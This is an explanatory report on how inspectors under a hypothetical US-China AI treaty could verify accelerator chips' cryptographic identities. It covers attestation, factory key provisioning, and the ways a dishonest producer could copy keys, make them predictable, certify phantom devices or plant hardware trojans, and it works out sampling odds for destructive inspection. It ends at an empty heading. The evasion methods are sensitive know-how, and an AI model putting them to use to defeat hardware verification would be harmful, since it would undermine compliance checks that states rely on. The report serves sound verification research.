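# Trusting the Factory That Gives AI Chips Their Identities in Treaty Inspections

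## What does a chip's identity prove to an inspector?

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on accelerators, which are chips designed for large parallel calculations, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. A leading system takes many thousands of them for months, so people who want states to limit or monitor AI development together tend to start with the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. The alternatives are harder to account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space.

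No agreement of this kind is in force. One proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training and tracks AI chips to check compliance. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation. A summit in Beijing the following month between Presidents Trump and Xi led to plans for government talks on AI safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, but such talks are a long way from chip inspections. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group with American and Chinese members, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that it would take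 more research and testing to find practical arrangements both countries could accept.

Suppose such an agreement exists anyway, and one state, the inspected state, declares 100,000 accelerators. At the $30,000 apiece that Baker and colleagues assume for an NVIDIA H100, they would cost about $3 billion. The inspecting side, which may be a rival state or an international body, sends an inspector to a data center to check some of the chips. For each one, the inspector has to decide whether it is one of the 100,000. A serial number on the package is little help, since anyone can print the same number twice, and taking the chip apart would destroy it. The remaining option is for the chip to identify itself cryptographically, and the rest of this section is about how much that proves.

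### Keys, certificates and the register

The method rests on a pair of numbers. One is a private key, which stays secret; the other is a public key, which a computer derives from the private one and which anybody may have. Cryptographers design the scheme so that the step back, from public to private, is too hard for any realistic computer. Write *d* for the private key and *Q* for the public key. A device that holds *d* can compute a digital signature on any message *m*:

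*s* = Sign(*d*, *m*)

Anyone who has *Q* can then run Verify(*Q*, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if *s* was made with the matching private key *d* and *m* has not changed since. The signature reveals nothing useful about *d*, so the verifier can confirm that the signer holds *d* without learning it.

In an accelerator, the private key that is unique to the chip is its identity key. It sits in a small part of the chip, the root of trust, on which the other security functions depend. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the architecture for such checks that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, apply the term to components that somebody has to vouch for from outside, because the device generates no evidence about them. (If the root of trust is bad, in other words, the rest of the chip will not expose it.)

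A public key is only a number, so the inspector needs a reason to connect it with a chip. That reason comes from enrollment, when someone records the chip's public key during or after production and certifies that it belongs to a genuine chip. The maker uses a factory signing key to sign a certificate stating that the holder of the private key for *Q* is a genuine accelerator of a certain model. Usually, a company's root key certifies lower keys, which then certify the chips, so an inspector who has the root's public key can check the whole chain.

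A certificate shows at best that a chip is genuine, but the inspector also needs to know whether it is one of the enrolled chips. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of a given make. In a treaty inspection, the inspector would use an identity register, which lists the public keys of all enrolled chips. A register of 100,000 chips would take up about ten megabytes.

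### One check, step by step

The message that a chip signs to state which chip it is and what firmware it runs (firmware being the built-in software that controls the hardware) goes by the name of attestation. A single check would run like this:

1. The inspector's own computer generates a random number *N*, too long for anyone to guess, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts *N* and a measurement of its firmware into a message *m*, signs *m* with its identity key, and returns the message, the signature and its certificate.
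3. The inspector confirms that *m* contains *N*. If it does, the chip signed after the inspector chose the number, and the reply cannot be a recording of an old one.
4. The inspector takes *Q* from the certificate and verifies the signature.
5. The inspector follows the certificates up to a root key that the inspecting side brought along, and checks that nobody has revoked any of them.
6. The inspector looks up *Q* in the identity register.

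Most of this is already routine in commercial computing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces the process on an H100 in confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's data from the machine's owner. NVIDIA burns an identity key into fuses on the silicon during manufacturing. The GPU mixes the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports, and the identity key signs the second key's certificate. Five certificates lead from the second key to NVIDIA's root. The checking software uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one supplied by the GPU's driver, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks for revoked certificates through an NVIDIA online service, then compares the signed report, which holds 64 records of measurements, with reference values downloaded from another NVIDIA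 service.

The routine doesn't include the treaty's register, but an agreement could add that fairly easily. It also depends on NVIDIA at nearly every step, for the key, the certificates, the revocation answers and the reference values. Attestation on Blackwell, the company's next generation of chips, also ends at the manufacturer's root, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

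### What a valid answer leaves open

If all six steps succeed, the mathematics shows only that something holding the private key for one entry in the register replied after the inspector sent *N*.

A valid signature does not prove that only one device holds the key, because a signature made with a copied key passes the same test. Suppose someone kept copies of the identity keys of 10,000 chips during production. The inspected state could move those 10,000 accelerators to an unlisted building and fill the gaps in the racks with cheap substitutes that carry the copied keys. The inspector would still count 100,000 devices and get 100,000 valid signatures. Checking every chip instead of a sample would not help, and neither would checking them all in the same second, because the moved accelerators would not respond to the inspector's checks.

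Even if only one copy of the key exists, the device that replied may not be the one in the rack. Wiring could carry *N* to the real accelerator in another city and bring the answer back. The random number rules out old recordings but not a live relay. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the same weakness in commercial use, where attestation does not show whose machine replied, so an attacker can pass off a machine at home as one in a well-guarded data center. The paper proposes that the organization running the data center sign a certificate for each of its machines. This works for a customer who trusts the organization, but in a treaty inspection the organization answers to the inspected state, so its signature adds little. The inspector has cruder methods, such as disconnecting everything else from the rack during the test. These may well be enough against relays, but they would not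 detect a substitute that contains a copied key.

A chip may be the one that someone enrolled and hold the only copy of its key, but the hardware around the key may still differ from the design that both sides agreed on. A hidden malicious change to the circuit, called a hardware trojan, leaves the signature intact. The firmware measurement offers limited protection, because firmware takes part in measuring itself when the chip starts, and Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own properties. They also mention that the designer could misstate the chip's performance. All 100,000 chips would then be present and genuine, but their total computing power would exceed what the state declared.

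How much a false identity matters depends on what the agreement uses identities for. If inspectors only count chips, a copied key makes the count wrong. Baker and colleagues also consider a more ambitious arrangement in which accelerators sign certificates about their own work, for instance that a particular model came from particular code and data. Someone with a copied key could sign such certificates on an ordinary computer, describing harmless work the accelerator never did.

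### Whom the inspector has to trust

None of this worries commercial customers much, because they trust the maker. A bank that rents GPUs from a cloud company may fear the cloud company's staff, or other tenants of the same building, but it has no particular reason to fear NVIDIA, which would lose business if it forged identities. In the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the party doing the checking trusts the manufacturer, or at least its hardware, though they warn that attackers who compromise the process that puts keys into devices can forge evidence. For the processors that Sakurai studied, the vendor knows the signing key or the secret behind it, and certifies the key on that basis. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models, assumes that the H100 hardware is trustworthy and excludes the possibility that someone physically swaps one GPU for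 another. That assumption is sensible for its purpose, but a treaty inspector is there largely to find out whether someone has swapped the GPUs.

Baker and colleagues assume a much harder threat model, in which a government may direct the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data center operator and the user to collude against the inspecting side. Inspectors then can't rely on one party's honesty to make up for doubts about another, whereas a customer who trusts the designer can leave it to check that the factory's layout matches the design. Several of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said they don't normally plan for this situation. Hardware security research often does treat the foundry (the factory that makes the wafers), or the plant that assembles and tests the chips, as suspect. A suspect designer is a further problem, because the agreed design may itself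 contain a backdoor and the reference values for legitimate firmware come from the same designer.

The inspecting side needs a check that would work even if the chip company went along with such a plan, whether or not anyone believes it would. A Chinese inspector in an American data center full of NVIDIA GPUs would depend on an American company's root key, and an American inspector examining Ascend chips in China would depend on Huawei's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that states may try to subvert chips during production, and proposes registering and monitoring the plants.

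Baker and colleagues conclude that verification by features inside the chip faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". One reason is the untrusted supply chain. Another is that individual researchers on low budgets have repeatedly got around the security features of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Chip companies also have to trade security against speed, and their customers pay for speed. Flaws in the silicon usually stay there for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data center GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Sound enrollment is necessary but not sufficient, since Sakurai reports that physical attacks disclosed in 2025 can extract signing keys from some finished processors.

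They still think the approach could work, because features inside the chip offer the most direct view of what it computes, the existing ones might turn out to be secure enough, and extensive disclosure of designs together with hardware inspection could perhaps deal with untrusted suppliers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic about verification in general. It finds that states could check many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need large investments first. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because states can also verify agreements by methods that do not use the chip maker's keys.

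Ansari suggests requiring hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. This seems reasonable for a chip that someone opens in a data center. It is harder to apply to the identity key, because someone who copies the key before it goes into the chip need not leave a mark on the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that cryptographic systems can revoke stolen keys, which keeps a theft from doing permanent damage, but the inspecting side can only revoke a key once it has some reason to think a copy exists.

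## Where are the keys made, and what could a dishonest producer do at each step?

Someone can copy an identity key before it goes into the chip, or during the short period when test equipment can still read the inside of a new chip. Who gets that chance depends on which companies handle the chip before it reaches a customer. NVIDIA, for example, designs accelerators but owns no foundry. TSMC in Taiwan makes the wafers for the H100, other companies supply the memory, and contractors do much of the testing and mount the chips on boards. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs from theft, describes the tradeoff in this arrangement, in which the designer gets the best fabrication technology but loses some assurance about what comes back. Any of these companies might cheat by choice or because a government ordered it to, which makes little difference to an inspector.

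### From the design to the finished board

The chip starts as code. The designer writes much of it, buys some blocks from other firms, and runs commercial software that turns the code into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the connections between them) and then into a layout. No chip exists yet, so there is no identity key, but the design can already contain secrets that every copy of the chip will share. For example, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* covers Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into their own products, and describes the token that unlocks an untested chip as a constant in the netlist. Some older chips in NVIDIA's Tegra line hold 64 shared keys in read-only memory, according to NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, and 46 of these are for companies that build products around the chip. A dishonest designer has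 more freedom than anyone later in the chain, because everyone else will build whatever the layout contains. The designer could weaken the random number generator or add a circuit that outputs the identity key when it receives a secret command.

A mask shop, often owned by the foundry, then writes the layout onto plates called masks. Light projects their patterns onto the wafer layer by layer. Every chip from one set of masks has the same circuit, so whatever distinguishes one chip from the next, including a unique key, has to come later. Someone who alters a mask alters every chip made from it, and someone with the layout may be able to read out shared secrets such as the Tegra keys.

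The foundry spends months printing and etching the wafers. An H100 is about as large as a chip can be, so only around 60 fit on a wafer, and the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example would take about 1,700 wafers even if every chip worked. The simplest abuse here is to run more wafers than ordered, and another 170 would hold about 10,000 chips.

At wafer test, needles touch each chip's contacts and power it on for the first time. The foundry may do this itself or leave it to a test house. The testers record which chips work and usually burn an identifier into each chip's fuses, tiny elements that a current changes permanently. OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust. Its *Device Provisioning* describes a sequence in which the testers burn in the identifier along with passwords that unlock the chip for later tests. The passwords reach each chip unencrypted. Chowdhury, Chaudhari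 and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe a sequence for outside assembly and test houses in which the chip also gets its identity key at wafer test.

Wafer test also produces the scrap count, and a dishonest producer could hide working chips there by reporting them as defective. Suppose 2,500 wafers hold 150,000 chips, and the test house reports that two-thirds of them work and delivers 100,000. If 73% actually work, it has kept 9,500 working chips that are recorded as scrap.

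An assembly house cuts up the wafer and packages the good chips. For an accelerator, packaging means mounting the processor next to stacks of memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon whose wiring connects them. According to *SAFE-SiP* (2025), a scheme for authenticating the parts in such packages, a compromised packaging company could hide a circuit in the interposer, listen to the signals between the chips, or help put surplus counterfeit parts into circulation.

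The package then goes to final test, perhaps at another company's plant. Machines check it again, sort it into a product grade and burn the fuses that fix its settings. OpenTitan chips also get their identity key and certificate at this stage. CHIPS Alliance describes the same sequence for Caliptra, but leaves chip companies free to choose another stage. The final test house therefore has a working chip, an open test port and a connection to whoever signs the certificates, even though it may never have made a wafer.

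Finally, a contract manufacturer solders the package onto a board, alongside other chips that have their own identities. For example, the switch trays that connect GPUs in some of NVIDIA's large systems contain a standard security chip called a TPM, and NVIDIA (2026) lists a key in it whose certificate comes from the TPM's manufacturer. An inspector would want the key that identifies an accelerator to be in the accelerator's own silicon, because someone could move a companion chip to another board and the identity would go with it.

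### Who certifies a new chip?

Chowdhury and colleagues keep the certificate authority away from the test floor. The test house reads the public key from each chip, lists it with the chip's identifier, signs the list, and sends it to a certificate facility over a secure connection. The facility turns each entry into a certificate request, which a certificate authority signs. The authority's root key can be kept at a site without a network connection, in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data but doesn't release its keys. The certificates are sent back, and the test house or the board manufacturer burns them into the chips and disables further access to that storage.

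In this arrangement, the facility handles no manufacturing secrets and the certificates contain none, so Chowdhury and colleagues see no added risk of exposure if a third party installs the certificates. They are right about secrecy, but the facility also certifies chips it has never seen. It can confirm that the list came from the test house unaltered, but this doesn't show that each public key on the list came from a genuine chip.

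Caliptra goes some way toward closing this gap. The sequence in the CHIPS Alliance guide runs roughly as follows:

1. The tester moves the chip from its raw state into a test state, programs the tokens that control later steps, and tests it.
2. The tester moves the chip into a manufacturing state and starts the procedure that writes a 64-byte device secret into the fuses.
3. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and produces a certificate request. It adds an HMAC, a kind of checksum that only someone with the right secret can compute.
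4. The tester passes both to a hardware security module on an isolated manufacturing network. The module checks the HMAC and signs the certificate.
5. The tester moves the chip into its production state. Fuses record each state, so the chip can't go back.

The HMAC is meant to stop a tester from inserting its own public key. But the module must share a secret with the chip to check the HMAC, and anyone else who learns that secret can compute a valid HMAC for a chip that doesn't exist. CHIPS Alliance leaves the details of securing the provisioning equipment out of the guide.

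OpenTitan's designers are more explicit about whom they trust. They assume that neither the foundry nor the test house will keep secrets, so they entrust secrets only to the chip itself and to a server with a hardware security module on the manufacturing floor. The server authenticates the chip, again with a shared secret, signs its certificate, and sends the certificate to an online device registry. The scheme assumes that the foundry and the test house do not collude to attack the authentication step, presumably because the foundry could find out how a chip proves it is genuine and the test house could use that knowledge. The designers have considered some mitigations for such an attack.

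This assumption is reasonable for two separate companies that would gain little from conspiring, but it fails in a treaty inspection if the same government can give orders to both.

NVIDIA describes three levels of certificate authority for the TPMs in its switch trays: a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and authorities for the manufacturing facilities, which directly certify the devices. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four authorities at the corresponding level for a newer switch tray, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. If a company finds a problem at one plant, it can revoke that plant's authority without affecting the others. But every plant with its own authority can produce certificates that lead back to the same root, so one dishonest plant is enough to make the whole system untrustworthy.

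These documents are about networking equipment, and an inspector shouldn't assume that GPUs work the same way. For the H100, Gu and colleagues found that an authority called the NVIDIA Provisioner signs each GPU's identity certificate. The name suggests a similar role, but they do not establish where the authority operates or whether each plant has one. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, refer to a key "fused onto the GPU" without explaining who generates it. Gu and colleagues complain that NVIDIA's overviews leave many technical details undefined. For a treaty, where the certificates are signed and who generates the keys would be among the most important of these details.

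An inspecting side might prefer to issue its own certificates, but hardware support for this varies even within one company. NVIDIA states that some of the security chips in its switch systems accept only NVIDIA certificates. The BlueField-3 network processor has additional slots for a customer's certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes another option, in which the chip signs its own certificate and the verifier looks up the public key in a trustworthy register. That would suit a treaty, which would need an identity register anyway. However, someone would still have to tell the register which keys belong to real chips, so the problem at the start of the chain would remain.

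Better record-keeping has the same limit. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) proposes recording each chip's creation and every later transfer in a permanent log that companies further down the supply chain can see. The log would make it hard to change a chip's history afterward, but it would not correct a false first entry.

### Where the key itself comes from

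An outside machine can generate the key and inject it into the chip, so the chip doesn't need a good random number generator of its own. Chowdhury and colleagues call this approach cost-effective and flexible, and Intel generates keys in advance at a dedicated facility. The key needs protection during injection. In OpenTitan's version, the chip generates a temporary key pair, and the server encrypts the secrets so that only that chip can decrypt them. Companies that use Tegra chips encrypt the fuse data at a secure site because, as NVIDIA notes, the factory floor may not have a high level of security.

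This kind of encryption keeps the test house's staff from reading the key in transit, but it doesn't protect it on the machine that generated it, which must have held the key in readable form. Some systems keep a copy on purpose. The patent *Onboarding software on secure devices to generate device identities* describes a server that stores a copy of each secret the factory put into a chip, so that the server can later work out the device's public keys without contacting the device.

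The chip can also generate its own secret from electrical noise, burn it into fuses and export only the public key. OpenTitan supports both this method and injection. This is a large improvement on injection because nobody outside the chip ever needs the private key. But the generator may be poor, the firmware running it may be malicious, or test equipment may be able to read the secret before someone locks the fuses. In Caliptra, for instance, the secret is written during the manufacturing state, when some debug access is open.

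A third source is the silicon itself. No two chips come out of a factory exactly alike, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns the small differences into a number. In one common type, tiny mismatches between a memory cell's transistors determine whether the cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. A few percent of the cells typically settle differently the next time, so the chip uses stored correction data to recover the same pattern. It then computes the key from that pattern, and the key isn't stored anywhere when the power is off.

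Chowdhury and colleagues consider PUFs one of the most effective options, because the foundry can't choose the pattern and the resulting keys are "unextractable". That is true if the PUF works as its designer says, but a dishonest designer could add a way to read the pattern in test mode, or replace the pattern with a number they chose.

From the outside, nobody can tell these methods apart, because each produces a chip that signs correctly and a public key that looks random. A producer could inject keys from a list while claiming that its chips generate their own, and the chips would pass every test that an inspector can run on a finished chip. To detect this, the inspector would need evidence about the circuit or about what happened in the factory.

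### Keeping copies of the keys

Copying private keys is the most convenient abuse for a state that wants to hide accelerators, because the substitutes it leaves in the racks can use the copied keys to pass identity checks as the chips it removed. It also involves little data, since the private keys of 100,000 chips, at 32 bytes each, total 3.2 megabytes, about the size of one photograph.

Cutting a chip open and imaging its circuits can't reveal whether its key was copied, because copying leaves no trace in the silicon. A manufacturer's statement can't settle the question either. NVIDIA states that the private keys for its GB200 switch systems are held only in the parts that use them. This may well be true, but an inspector can't confirm it by examining the parts.

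Two thefts show that secrets can be stolen even from companies trying to protect them. A SIM card holds a secret key that it shares with the phone company, so the card maker has to deliver a copy of each key to the phone company. On February 19, 2015, The Intercept reported that American and British spies had hacked Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, in 2010 and 2011 (Mok, 2015, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy*). Gemalto was making about two billion cards a year. The Intercept relied on documents from Edward Snowden, including a secret British one from 2010, and Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015) quotes its claim that a joint unit of the two countries' agencies had carried out the operation and stolen encryption keys.

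The number of keys the agencies got is in dispute. DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015) reported that Gemalto, which took six days to publish its findings, accepted that an attack had "probably occurred" but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. According to IAPP's *Gemalto shares findings of NSA GCHQ hacking investigation*, the company said that the intruders had reached only its office networks, and that stolen keys would expose calls on second-generation networks but not on newer ones. Gemalto also said that the documents mentioned 300,000 keys from a Somali phone company that had never been its customer. Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* noted that security researchers who spoke to The Intercept thought Gemalto was playing down the attack. The public learned of the operation from a leak about four years later, and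 nothing about the cards themselves would have revealed it.

The other theft was at RSA Security, then part of the American company EMC. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute or so. Each token computes its codes from a secret seed, and the customer's server uses the same seed to check them. RSA kept copies of the seeds. On March 17, 2011, the company disclosed that intruders had taken information related to SecurID, without saying exactly what. After an attack on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin that May, RSA confirmed that the attackers had used the information stolen in March, and offered many customers replacement tokens. About 40 million tokens were in use, and EMC put the cost at $66 million for one quarter.

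In both cases, the system required copies of the secrets to exist outside the device. An accelerator's identity key is different, since the inspector needs only the public half. The producer has no technical need to keep the private half, or even to know it, if the chip generates the key. But outsiders took these companies' secrets against their will. A producer that wants to keep the keys, or whose government wants them kept, can do so much more easily than an outsider can steal them.

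### Making keys predictable

A producer doesn't have to store copies if it can calculate the keys again later. Suppose the generator picks a random number *r* of only 40 bits and stretches it with a hash function *H*, which turns any input into a scrambled output of fixed length:

*d* = *H*(*r*)

The private key *d* is 256 bits long and passes the usual statistical tests for randomness, but it is one of only 2^40 (about 1.1 × 10^12) possible values, compared with about 1.2 × 10^77 for a truly random 256-bit key.

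Anyone who knows the method can try every *r*, computing *d*, deriving the public key, and looking for it in the identity register. A well-equipped server can do this about a million times a second, so the whole search takes a little under 13 days. One search finds the key of every chip in the register. With real 256-bit keys, a million such servers would need around 4 × 10^57 years.

The inspecting side would have trouble noticing the weakness. It might check the register for repeated keys, but among 100,000 keys drawn from 2^40 values, the chance of finding even one matching pair is about 0.5%. If the inspecting side guessed the method, it could run the search too, which is a reason for a careful producer to avoid this design. The producer would be better off with a long secret *K* and the chip's serial number *i*:

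*d* = *H*(*K*, *i*)

These keys look perfectly random to anyone without *K*, but the producer can use *K*, which fits in 32 bytes, to recalculate every key it ever issued.

Whether a deliberate weakness in the keys leaves a trace depends on where the keys are generated. If an outside machine generates them, the chips are normal and there is nothing to find in them. If the chip generates its own keys, the weakness has to be in its circuits, its built-in code, or firmware that the factory loaded for the purpose and may have erased afterward. An inspector who has the agreed design could in principle find a change in the circuits or built-in code. That makes keys generated on the chip easier to check than keys loaded from outside.

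Generators can also fail without any bad intent. Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied a software library with which smart cards and other security chips generated their own keys for RSA, an older signature and encryption method whose security depends on two large secret prime numbers. Apparently to save time, the library looked only for primes of the form

*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

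where *M* is a fixed product of small primes. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime should have 1,024 bits of its own, but *M* is known and about 971 bits long. Only *k* and *a* vary, and the structure lets an attacker narrow them down.

A team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed the flaw, known as ROCA, in October 2017. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take one processor core about 140 years, or cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100. Estonia had issued around 750,000 identity cards with the flaw since 2014, and suspended their certificates on November 3, 2017. The library had been in use for about five years, and chips containing it had passed formal security evaluations.

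The researchers' test could recognize a key affected by ROCA almost instantly, because the structure of the primes shows up in the public key. A deliberate weakness like the one with the secret *K* leaves no such sign. It would also be harder to repair in an accelerator than ROCA was in Estonia's cards. Estonia could update most of them remotely and move them to another type of key, but an accelerator whose identity comes from a secret in its fuses can't get a new identity unless the design allows it. Caliptra's design does, by including fuses for randomness that someone adds after delivery.

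### Certifying devices that should not exist

Whoever controls the factory signing key, or the list of public keys sent for signing, can create an identity with no accelerator behind it. The private key for that identity might be in a cheap circuit board or in a file on an ordinary computer. Suppose a state buys 100,000 accelerators and enrolls 90,000 of them, along with 10,000 devices that can only sign. The register has the right number of entries, and no key is duplicated. The other 10,000 accelerators have no identities, but they will compute just as well without them unless the design prevents it.

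*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a related case, in which an untrusted test facility reads a chip's identifier during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. The proposed design encrypts the identifier and checks whether the chip is already registered. The check helps only if the real chip is registered first, because otherwise the real chip looks like the fake. The encryption relies on a hardware security module working properly inside the untrusted facility.

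Companies already pay to prevent ordinary versions of this. Certicom sells a system for tracking keys through factories, and advertises it as a way to prevent contract manufacturers from programming the same key into devices twice and keys from going missing at outside assembly and test houses. The keys are for HDCP, a copy-protection method for video, and a licensee that mishandles them can be liable for up to $8 million per product. Certicom has an interest in making these problems sound common, but they probably do happen sometimes, since it built a product to prevent them.

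The genuine accelerators show no trace of this abuse, even when opened, whether or not they are in the register. An inspector would soon discover that the false device isn't an accelerator by opening it, or by disconnecting it from everything else and giving it a large calculation to do. The factory's books may also hold evidence, because 10,000 extra chips require extra wafers, memory and packages. A producer can leave these out of its own records, but its suppliers have records too.

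Someone at the factory who compares the number of chips leaving final test with the number of new entries in the register could catch a false certificate on the day of enrollment. This comparison wouldn't detect copied keys, because the counts would still match if the factory had kept a copy of every key. In the data center, false certificates and copied keys look alike because both depend on a substitute that can't do an accelerator's work.

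### Altering the hardware

A producer can also tamper with the chip itself instead of with enrollment. A hardware trojan might reveal the identity key to someone who knows the right command, weaken the random number generator, or report approved firmware while the chip runs something else. The designer can include the trojan in the layout, the mask shop or foundry can add it without telling the designer, and a packaging company can put one in the interposer.

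Unlike a copied key, a trojan has to be physically present in every chip it affects. Inspectors may therefore be able to find it by destructive sampling, which means picking chips at random, removing their layers and comparing the circuits with the agreed design. How well this works depends on how small the change is, how closely the inspectors can look, and whether they have an untampered design to compare with.

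The foundry can also choose roughly how many chips to alter. If it changes a mask and uses it for the whole order, any chip in the sample will contain the trojan. It could instead make a second version of one mask and use it for a few wafers, which would keep most of the order clean but leave the foundry with an extra mask to hide. If the trojan reveals keys, the foundry doesn't need to copy them during enrollment, so two governments could watch every key go into every chip and still miss the trojan.

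## Could inspectors trust chips made in the inspected state's own factories?

When a state makes its own accelerators, one government may be able to give orders to the designer, the foundry, the test house and the certificate authority. It could then commit one or more of the abuses described above, with no honest company involved to notice. If the inspecting side has nobody in the factory, it can examine only the finished chips and the documents the other state hands over.

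Both China and the United States could be in this position. Huawei designs China's Ascend accelerators, and SMIC, a Shanghai foundry whose large shareholders include state funds, makes processors for them. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has had to rely on older machines and 7-nanometer-class processes. (Process names no longer match any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means denser circuits.) Foreign companies used to supply the memory. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 series, due in 2026, would use Huawei's own memory, which would bring nearly the whole supply chain inside China.

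The United States has the leading chip designers but has depended on Taiwan to make their chips. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production on a 4-nanometer process in late 2024, and in October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC showed the plant's first wafer of Blackwell processors. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then. Intel can design, make and package chips itself, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company. The stake came without a board seat, but that would probably do little to reassure a Chinese inspector, just as SMIC's formal independence would do little to reassure an American one.

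### From the finished chip back to the design

Baker and colleagues outline a way to check chips after production, using methods that the industry already has for analyzing failures and settling patent disputes. It would go roughly like this:

1. The inspected state discloses the design, both as a netlist and as the layout that went to the foundry.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random, preferably from racks in use, so that the producer can't prepare special ones for them.
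3. A laboratory takes each chip out of its package. Several pieces of silicon may share one metal lid, which technicians mill off.
4. The technicians cut through one chip to learn the material and thickness of each layer, then remove the layers of the others one at a time by polishing or etching.
5. An electron microscope photographs each layer as it comes into view. The microscope sees only a tiny area at once, so software joins thousands of images together.
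6. Software finds the transistors and wires in the images, reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the disclosed one.

*SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on reverse engineering chips, notes that the best microscope settings differ between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip. To repeat each other's findings, two states would therefore each need some practice with that chip.

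For the comparison in the last step, inspectors have to confirm that the silicon matches the disclosed layout and that the layout matches the disclosed netlist, with nothing extra in it. For the second check, they could instead rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may not give the same result twice, and cite an Amazon estimate that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

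Opening chips can expose false claims about where they were made. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Identifying a chip's manufacturer is much easier than detecting whether someone has changed a few of its billions of transistors.

Electrical tests would be cheaper and would leave the chip intact, but they aren't sensitive enough. A laboratory can compare a chip's power consumption with that of a known clean chip. According to *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), such comparisons usually miss trojans more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. For an H100, with 80 billion transistors, the limit would be around 8 million transistors at best, and a useful trojan may need fewer than ten. The laboratory also has no obvious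 way to get a known clean chip if one government controls the factory.

### How many chips to open

Because imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose the inspected state has altered *n* of its chips, and the inspectors pick each chip with probability *p*. Any one altered chip escapes with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is

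*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example, a sample of 100 means *p* = 0.001 and a sample of 1,000 means *p* = 0.01:

| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chance of catching at least one with 100 sampled | With 1,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.996% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | practically 100% |

(If the inspectors take exactly 100 or 1,000 chips instead of deciding separately for each one, the results change by less than half a percentage point.)

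Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest sampling about 1 in 1,000 of the security processors that would monitor accelerators. The arithmetic is the same for these devices, and they also get a 63% chance that the sample contains at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Their footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance that the sample contains none. They would run extensive functional tests on the sampled devices and keep the most expensive imaging for a random part of the sample.

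The number of altered chips matters most, and the size of the whole stock hardly matters except through *p*. This helps the inspectors if the violation has to be large. If a state altered 5,000 chips to hide 5,000 accelerators' worth of computing, a sample of 100 would very likely include at least one of them. But if inspectors rely on accelerators to sign statements about their own work, a few altered chips might be enough to produce false statements. If only one chip is altered, a sample of 100 has a 0.1% chance of including it, and a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance.

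The table also assumes that the laboratory recognizes an altered chip when it examines one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its method can detect the kind of change the foundry made. All the altered chips probably contain the same change, so if the laboratory can't detect it in one, it won't detect it in the others. The 63.2% in the table then falls to 31.6%, and even opening every chip would not raise it above 50%.

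### What laboratories have found in real chips

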